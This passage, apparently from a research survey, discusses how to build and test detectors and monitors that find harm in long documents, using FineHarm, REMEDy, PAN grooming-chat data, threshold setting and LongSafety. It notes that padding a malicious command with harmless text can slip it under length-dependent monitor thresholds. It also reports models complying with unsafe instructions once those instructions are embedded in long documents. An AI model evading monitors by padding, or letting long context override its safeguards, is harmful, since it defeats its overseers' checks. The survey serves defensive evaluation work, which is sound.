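In *From Judgment to Interference*, Li, Sheng and colleagues (2025) wanted to stop a harmful reply while a model was still writing it. A detector trained only on finished replies isn't trained to judge unfinished ones, so they built FineHarm, a set of 29,000 prompts and replies with a label for every word of each reply. A language model marked each sentence as harmful or harmless, and a program then marked the nouns, verbs and adjectives in harmful sentences as harmful words. They had also tried asking a language model to pick out the harmful words directly, but a manual check showed poor results.

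Their monitor scores every token as it appears and stops the reply after a set number of harmful ones, between one and ten. It learns from the word labels and the reply labels together. During training, a penalty ties the two to the standard assumption. If c is the predicted probability that the reply is harmful and t is the highest probability for any token, the penalty is

−log(1 − c + c·t)

With c at 0.9, a highest token probability of 0.1 gives a penalty of 1.66, while 0.9 gives a penalty of 0.09. The penalty is therefore large when the monitor rates a reply as harmful but rates none of its tokens as harmful.

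| Model size (parameters) | Reply labels, finished replies | Reply labels, unfinished replies | Word and reply labels, unfinished replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 95.7 | 88.8 | 95.6 |
| 1.5 billion | 98.2 | 87.8 | 97.9 |
| 7 billion | 92.8 | 78.6 | 97.5 |

*All figures are macro-F1 scores in percent.*

The monitor needed on average only the first 18% of a reply when trained with word labels, whereas the largest model trained without them wrongly stopped 37% of harmless replies. This is a strong result for live monitoring, but the comparison favours word labels because the models trained on reply labels learned only from complete replies, with no pooling over token scores. A max-pooling detector trained on the same reply labels would have been a fairer comparison, because it learns to score tokens throughout a reply.

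The harmless replies were also easier than real ones. The researchers collected 29,564 of them but kept only 16,245, apparently because they dropped any reply with a sentence the language model had marked as harmful. Those are the replies most likely to cause false alarms. The word labels are also crude. If the model marks "Build the bomb in your kitchen" as harmful, "kitchen" is labeled harmful too, which is the greeting problem on a smaller scale.

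*REMEDy* (Piano, Battistin and colleagues, 2026) describes 6,011 prompts with marks on harmful actions, their targets, and phrases that only sound harmful, such as "kill the lights". Human annotators marked the first 1,000 prompts. A language model drafted the marks for later prompts, and people reviewed each draft.

They then trained three language models with different parts of these labels and tested them on OR-Bench-hard, a set of harmless prompts that look unsafe. The table shows the share of these prompts that each model wrongly flagged.

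| Model | Before training | Prompt labels only | Spans, except those that only sound harmful | All spans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 (3 billion parameters) | 19% | 32% | 27% | 17% |
| Mistral (7 billion) | 25% | 34% | 31% | 30% |
| Gemma 2 (9 billion) | 85% | 32% | 36% | 18% |

On ordinary test sets, training on prompt labels alone worked about as well as training on spans. On WildGuard, for example, F1 scores were 0.83 to 0.86 with prompt labels and 0.81 to 0.84 with all spans. The two methods differed on harmless prompts that contained alarming words. Training on prompt labels made two of the three models flag more of these prompts than before, as we would expect from the greeting example if the word were "kill" instead.

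The data already included about 1,000 harmless prompts with misleading words, so adding harmless documents that contain an innocent phrase may reduce this problem without removing it. Marking the misleading phrases helped further, but the size of the benefit is uncertain. Gemma's rate with all spans is 18% in this comparison but 25% in the paper's main results, which average three splits of the data. The full training also used a third prompt label, "doubtful", which may account for part of the gain.

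Label counts give a rough idea of the labeling effort involved. Liu and colleagues had five times as many tweet labels as bag labels. For REMEDy, people had to check thousands of short prompts. FineHarm needed no human word labels, but a language model had to judge at least 435,000 sentences. At 20 tokens per sentence, 17 coding transcripts of 500,000 tokens each would require about as many judgments.

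Under the standard assumption, an operator needs finer labels only for harmful documents. Reviewers could start with the span the detector scores highest in each one. In the example of the banned accounts, they would soon find the greeting and could label it harmless without reading every message in every account.

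## How to test a detector for long documents

A detector can score well on a test of long documents without being able to find harm in them. It might detect where researchers pasted in the harmful passages, or flag every document above a certain length. To rule this out, the harmless documents have to match the harmful ones in length, subject and how they were put together. The test also needs enough harmless documents to measure a very low false positive rate, and labels that show where the harm is.

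### Inserting harmful passages

Many tests insert a short harmful passage into a long harmless text. The researcher then knows where the harm is and can vary its position, its share of the document or the document's length while keeping the rest constant. Ghorbanpour and Fraser used random lists of sentences so they could be sure which variable caused a change in performance, though they acknowledge that these lists lack the structure of real documents. The harmful sentences in such a list are also no more out of place than the harmless ones.

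A passage inserted into a coherent document doesn't fit the text around it. If a researcher adds a threat to a conversation about frying onions, the subject and tone change abruptly, and the next message is about onions again, with no mention of the threat. A detector that reacts to abrupt changes would flag the passage without recognising it as a threat. This may be why Martin and Roger's monitor, which was fine-tuned on inserted one-line attacks, improved so little on subtler cases.

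Insertion can also make a test too hard, because real harm has consequences that a detector can use, while an inserted threat or command has none unless the researcher writes them. The recipient of a real threat might plead, argue or stop replying. In *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?*, Nguyen-Thanh, Fang and colleagues (2026) describe an agent that clicks the wrong link at step 12 and spends later steps trying to recover, and they point out that such later steps can look worse than the original mistake.

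A good control is to insert a harmless passage of the same length and format as the harmful one, in the same place. If a detector flags 1% of the untouched conversations, 15% of those with an inserted harmless message and 90% of those with an inserted threat, it is partly detecting the insertion itself.

The filler can also reveal the answer. *The Oversight Gap* uses filler chosen independently of the label, and an automatic check for leaks found two filler strings that happened to contain possible answers. In the long prompts of Kramár and colleagues, some attacks come just before the last code repository, a position they don't list for harmless requests. A detector trained on such prompts could learn that a request in that position is an attack, although most of their probes were trained only on short prompts.

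### Stories and chat logs

Documents that were originally long have no joins between spliced passages, and the harm in them can develop gradually. Stories with reader warnings, which *MIL-BERT* learned to predict, are one source of such documents. Each warning applies to the whole story and doesn't identify the passage that prompted it. A researcher also can't move a violent scene from the beginning to the end without rewriting the story, so it is hard to separate the effects of position, length and subject.

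Another source is chat logs from grooming cases, in which an adult builds a relationship with a child to exploit them sexually. Much of this research uses data from PAN's competition *Sexual Predator Identification 2012*. Vogt, Leser and Akbik (2021) describe how the organisers built the collection in *Early Detection of Sexual Predators in Chats*. The grooming chats came from Perverted Justice, an organisation whose adult volunteers posed as children to help convict offenders. The other chats came from public chat rooms and the website Omegle. The organisers split each conversation wherever it paused for more than 25 minutes and dropped segments with more than 150 messages. This left about 222,000 segments, 2.58% of them from grooming chats.

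The harmless chats include sexual conversations between consenting adults, which make the test harder because they share much of their vocabulary with grooming. Bogdanova, Rosso and Solorio (2014), in *Exploring High-Level Features for Detecting Cyberpedophilia*, found that short sequences of characters were enough to distinguish grooming from general chat, but that grooming was harder to distinguish from sexual chat between adults.

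The grooming chats are less realistic, because no children took part in them. Vogt and colleagues cite research that found no forceful persuasion or extortion in the volunteers' chats, although both occur in real cases. Powell, Casey and Rouse (2021) studied chats between offenders and real children in *Online child sexual offenders' language use in real-time chats*. They found that the offenders' tactics followed no fixed order and consisted mainly of requests for sexual activity. Virginia Tech's undated project page *PJ vs IGDD Datasets* reports a big difference between the language of real teenagers and that of adults posing as teenagers.

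Since the volunteers appear only in the grooming chats, a detector could succeed by recognising adults who pretend to be children. *Detecting Relevant Information in High-Volume Chat Logs* (2023) reports a system with an F1 score of 99% on the PAN data, but that score doesn't measure how well the system would protect a real child.

Splitting the chats caused further problems. Many short segments of grooming chats contain no predatory language, so their labels are misleading. Segments also tend to begin with greetings because they follow a break, while a live detector usually starts reading in the middle of a conversation.

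### The length confound

Vogt and colleagues wanted to detect grooming early in a conversation, so they needed whole chats. They found 497 complete grooming chats, with a median length of 1,055 messages, but no complete harmless ones. Their collection, PANC, therefore combines full grooming chats with harmless segments of at most 150 messages. A rule that flagged every chat with more than 150 messages, whatever its content, would catch over half of the grooming chats and raise no false alarms.

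They avoided this problem by measuring accuracy on segments of the grooming chats and using the complete chats only to measure how early an alarm came. But they don't know how well accuracy on segments predicts accuracy on whole chats.

In *Revisiting Early Detection of Sexual Predators via Turn-level Optimization*, An, Ryu and colleagues (2025) compared detectors on 69 complete grooming chats, averaging 2,050 turns, and 11,733 harmless segments, averaging 36 turns, which they treated as complete chats. A detector that ignored the text and raised an alarm at random, with a 0.1% chance at each turn, would flag 87% of chats with 2,050 turns and only 3.5% of chats with 36. The three older detectors in the comparison flagged every grooming chat, but this is weak evidence that they recognise grooming, because they work on windows of 50 messages and the average harmless chat is too short to fill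 one.

The test needs long harmless chats, ideally one for each grooming chat, with a similar length and subject. Researchers can check how well the lengths match by using each chat's number of turns as its score. If the match is good, the AUC of this score will be close to 0.5. Cutting the grooming chats down to 36 turns would be a poor alternative, since many of the pieces would contain no grooming.

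Length can also be real evidence, because a longer conversation has more opportunities for harm. An operator may reasonably use it, but a test should show how much of the detector's performance comes from length alone.

### One harmful document in 10,000

A test set usually has a far larger share of harmful documents than real traffic does. If b is the share of documents that are harmful, r the recall (the share of harmful documents that the detector catches) and f the false positive rate, then the share of flagged documents that are harmful, called *precision*, is

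precision = r·b / [r·b + f·(1 − b)]

On long prompts, the probe that Kramár and colleagues selected had a recall of about 97% and a false positive rate of 1.23%. If one prompt in 10,000 were an attack, then among a million prompts the probe would catch about 97 of the 100 attacks and flag about 12,300 harmless prompts. Only about 0.78% of the flagged prompts would be attacks, so reviewers would have to check about 128 flagged prompts for each attack they found.

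| Share of documents that are harmful | Share of flagged documents that are harmful |
|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 98.7% |
| 1 in 100 | 44% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 7.3% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.78% |

An and colleagues' results show the same effect. One older detector's precision fell from 0.188 to 0.047 when the number of harmless chats for every grooming chat in the test set rose from 10 to 170. Precision and F1 scores are therefore not comparable between test sets with different proportions of grooming chats.

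Real rates are hard to measure. Peersman, Vaassen and colleagues (2012), in *Conversation Level Constraints on Pedophile Detection in Chat Rooms*, counted 142 predators among the 97,671 users in PAN's training data, or 0.15%. Harm seems to be much rarer on a large platform. Roblox (2025) says its users send 6.1 billion chat messages a day, and that its Sentinel system helped it submit about 1,200 reports of possible child exploitation in half a year. That is about one report per 900 million messages, but a report can cover many messages and some cases go undetected.

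In the 1-in-10,000 example, the false positive rate would have to fall to about 0.01% for half of the flagged prompts to be attacks. Showing with 95% confidence that the rate is below 0.01% would take about 30,000 independent harmless documents, even if the detector raised no false alarms on any of them. At 900,000 tokens each, those documents would contain 27 billion tokens.

The acceptable number of false alarms depends on what happens after an alarm. PAN ranked systems for finding predators by a version of the F score that favours precision, to save police time. Peersman and colleagues objected that it matters more to keep every predator on the list while making the list short enough to check. In validation, their simplest classifier reduced more than 32,000 users to 149 and missed four of the 60 predators. Their final system flagged 54 users but missed nine predators. A single combined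 score hides the choice between finding five more predators and checking 95 fewer users.

### One threshold or several

A developer who sets the alarm threshold on short documents may get far more false alarms on long ones, as Kramár and colleagues did with their 20-head MultiMax probe.

The earlier max-pooling example, in which scores average 0 for harmless spans and 5 for harmful ones, can show the effect of separate thresholds. Suppose short documents have 10 spans, long ones have 1,000, and 99% of documents are short.

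| Threshold | Short harmless documents flagged | Long harmless documents flagged | Harmful spans caught in short documents | Harmful spans caught in long documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.09 for all, set on short documents | 1% | 63% | 97% | 97% |
| 3.25 for all, set on the mixture | 0.6% | 44% | 96% | 96% |
| 4.26 for all, set on long documents | 0.01% | 1% | 77% | 77% |
| 3.09 for short, 4.26 for long | 1% | 1% | 97% | 77% |

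In the second row, the overall false positive rate is 1%, but the detector flags 44% of long harmless documents, which is visible only when each length is measured separately. Using a separate threshold for each length keeps the rate at 1% for both without lowering recall on short documents. It doesn't make the detector better at judging long documents, where it still misses 23% of harmful spans.

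Thresholds that rise with document length also give attackers an incentive to add padding. A malicious command that scores 4 would trigger an alarm in a document of 10 spans but not in one of 1,000, so harmless text can suppress the alarm even with max pooling. A live monitor can keep any alarm it has already raised, but this doesn't help if the attacker puts the padding first. An operator worried about such attacks may prefer a single threshold and accept more false alarms on long documents.

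Setting a threshold for long documents is difficult when few harmless examples exist. If a detector flags one of 100 long harmless documents, the 95% confidence interval for its false positive rate runs from about 0.03% to 5.4%. There are several ways to get by with little data:

- **Use unlabelled traffic.** If only one document in 10,000 is harmful, a threshold that flags 1% of all long documents also flags very nearly 1% of the harmless ones. This is the best option for an operator that already has long documents to sample.
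- **Join short harmless documents.** This produces as many long examples as necessary, but the result jumps between subjects and may contain a wider range of alarming words than a real document.
- **Extrapolate from shorter documents.** The developer can estimate how the false positive rate grows with length and extend the curve. Assuming that spans are independent will usually set the threshold too high, because false alarms tend to cluster, and the detector will then miss more harm.

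Another approach is to correct the score for length. Roblox compares each message with examples of harmless and harmful chat, then measures the *skewness* of a user's scores, which is high when a few scores lie far above the rest. Two users with suspicious scores on 1% of their messages have about the same skewness, however much each of them writes. Roblox says this avoids false alarms about talkative users and keeps rare harmful messages from disappearing in an average. It gives no error rates. Trained analysts review the cases the system flags.

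### Finding the right span

A detector's ability to point to the right place needs its own score, because a reviewer can't read 128 documents of 900,000 tokens to find one attack. In the PAN competition, the team that was best at identifying predators scored 0.9346 on that task and 0.0002 on identifying the predators' most incriminating lines. The best team at finding lines scored 0.4762 and came seventh at identifying predators. The line scores were low partly because the organisers gave no labelled examples and no guidelines on which lines counted.

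Early-detection research scores the timing of alarms. Vogt and colleagues multiply the F1 score by a speed factor, which is 1 minus the median of this penalty over the grooming chats that the detector flags:

penalty = −1 + 2 / [1 + exp(−p·(l − 1))]

Here l is the number of messages before the alarm and p controls how fast the penalty grows. They set p so that the penalty reaches 0.5 at message 90, by which point a typical grooming chat contains about 20 grooming messages. Their best detector raised its alarm after a median of 18 messages. But an alarm triggered by an innocent greeting also scores well under this formula, as long as the chat later turns out to be grooming.

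An and colleagues therefore counted an alarm as correct only if it came at a turn that annotators had marked as risky. Under this rule, the F1 score of the same type of detector fell from 0.355 to 0.089. Judging by the published figures, its alarm came at a risky turn in only about 15 of the 69 grooming chats, compared with 59 for An and colleagues' own detector, which learned from labelled turns. The older detector's recall is still 1.000 under both measures, apparently because premature alarms count as false positives, not misses. Reporting the share of grooming chats with an alarm at a risky turn would be clearer.

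Research on why AI agents fail also provides evidence from long transcripts, although the errors are mostly ordinary mistakes. *LongRCA Bench* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) contains 1,140 failed transcripts averaging 156 steps. People marked the earliest decisive error in each transcript that the agent never repaired. The best of six methods found the exact step in 24.1% of transcripts and came within five steps in 37.4%. It correctly named the agent role responsible in 51.1%, compared with 40.3% for always naming the most common role in each source.

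A margin of five steps on either side of the labeled step is more lenient for short transcripts. It covers 11 steps, which is 7% of a 156-step transcript but half of a 22-step one, the average length in an older benchmark called Who&When. The labels are also uncertain. When two people annotated the same transcript in LongRCA Bench, they chose the same step in 40.3% of cases and were more than 20 steps apart in 38.1%. A test should report how often annotators agree, since a detector that disagrees with the label isn't always wrong.

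Span scores also depend on position and length. *TrajAudit* (2026) found 19% to 26% of the errors in the first fifth of a transcript, depending on the underlying language model, and 54% to 57% of those near the middle. On the longest quarter of transcripts in *AgentProcessBench* (2026), accuracy at judging individual steps was 3.8 to 13.5 points lower, and accuracy at finding the first error was 10.8 to 21.7 points lower. Measuring only accuracy on individual steps would have hidden much of the decline.

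### What to report

The main result should be recall at a fixed false positive rate for whole documents, reported separately for each range of lengths. The operator can base that rate on the number of documents reviewers can check. If a million documents arrive each day, 100 of them are harmful, and reviewers can check 500, the false positive rate can be at most about 0.04%.

Within each range of lengths, evaluators should report recall by the position of the harm and by the witness rate. The number of harmful spans also matters. A document with one harmful span in 100 has the same witness rate as a document with ten in 1,000, but a max-pooling detector has ten chances to find a harmful span in the second.

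Four ranges of length, three positions and three witness rates make 36 combinations. With 100 documents for each, the test needs 3,600 harmful documents. Even then, a recall of 90% in one combination would have a 95% confidence interval of about 83% to 94%. The only realistic way to get so many controlled examples is to insert harmful passages into harmless documents. Testing on natural documents can then show whether the results hold without the seams that insertion leaves, even if there are only enough for a few combinations.

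The span score should cover all harmful documents, including those the detector missed. Otherwise, a detector that flags only the easiest cases will get an inflated score, because the harm in those cases is also easier to locate. Raff and Holt's marker test can also show whether the detector relies on the absence of harmless text.

### What existing long-context benchmarks measure

A benchmark for long-document safety may test how safely a model replies rather than how well it detects harm. *LongSafety* (Lu, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) gives a model a document and an instruction meant to provoke an unsafe answer, then judges the model's reply. The 1,543 documents average 5,424 words. A model passes a case only if it replies safely both when the instruction comes before the document and when it comes after. Of the 16 models tested, 14 passed fewer than 55% of the cases. One small Llama model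 replied safely to 74.2% of the instructions on their own but passed only 13.4% of the cases with documents.

These results suggest that long documents weaken a model's safeguards. They provide little evidence about whether the model could detect harm, because a model can recognise a harmful request and still comply with it. The benchmark also has no harmless examples, so it can't be used to calculate a false positive rate, and a model that refused every request would presumably get a perfect score.

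LongSafety's judge is the part of the benchmark that most resembles a detector. One language model lists the risks in the instruction, another summarises the document, and a third uses both to classify the reply. The judge was right 92% of the time on the researchers' test set. But the third model is never given the full document, so this figure doesn't measure how well a detector finds a harmful span in a long text. A related benchmark, LongSafetyBench, uses multiple-choice questions to test whether models can recognise harm. That is closer to detection, but a monitor has to flag harm without a list of possible answers.
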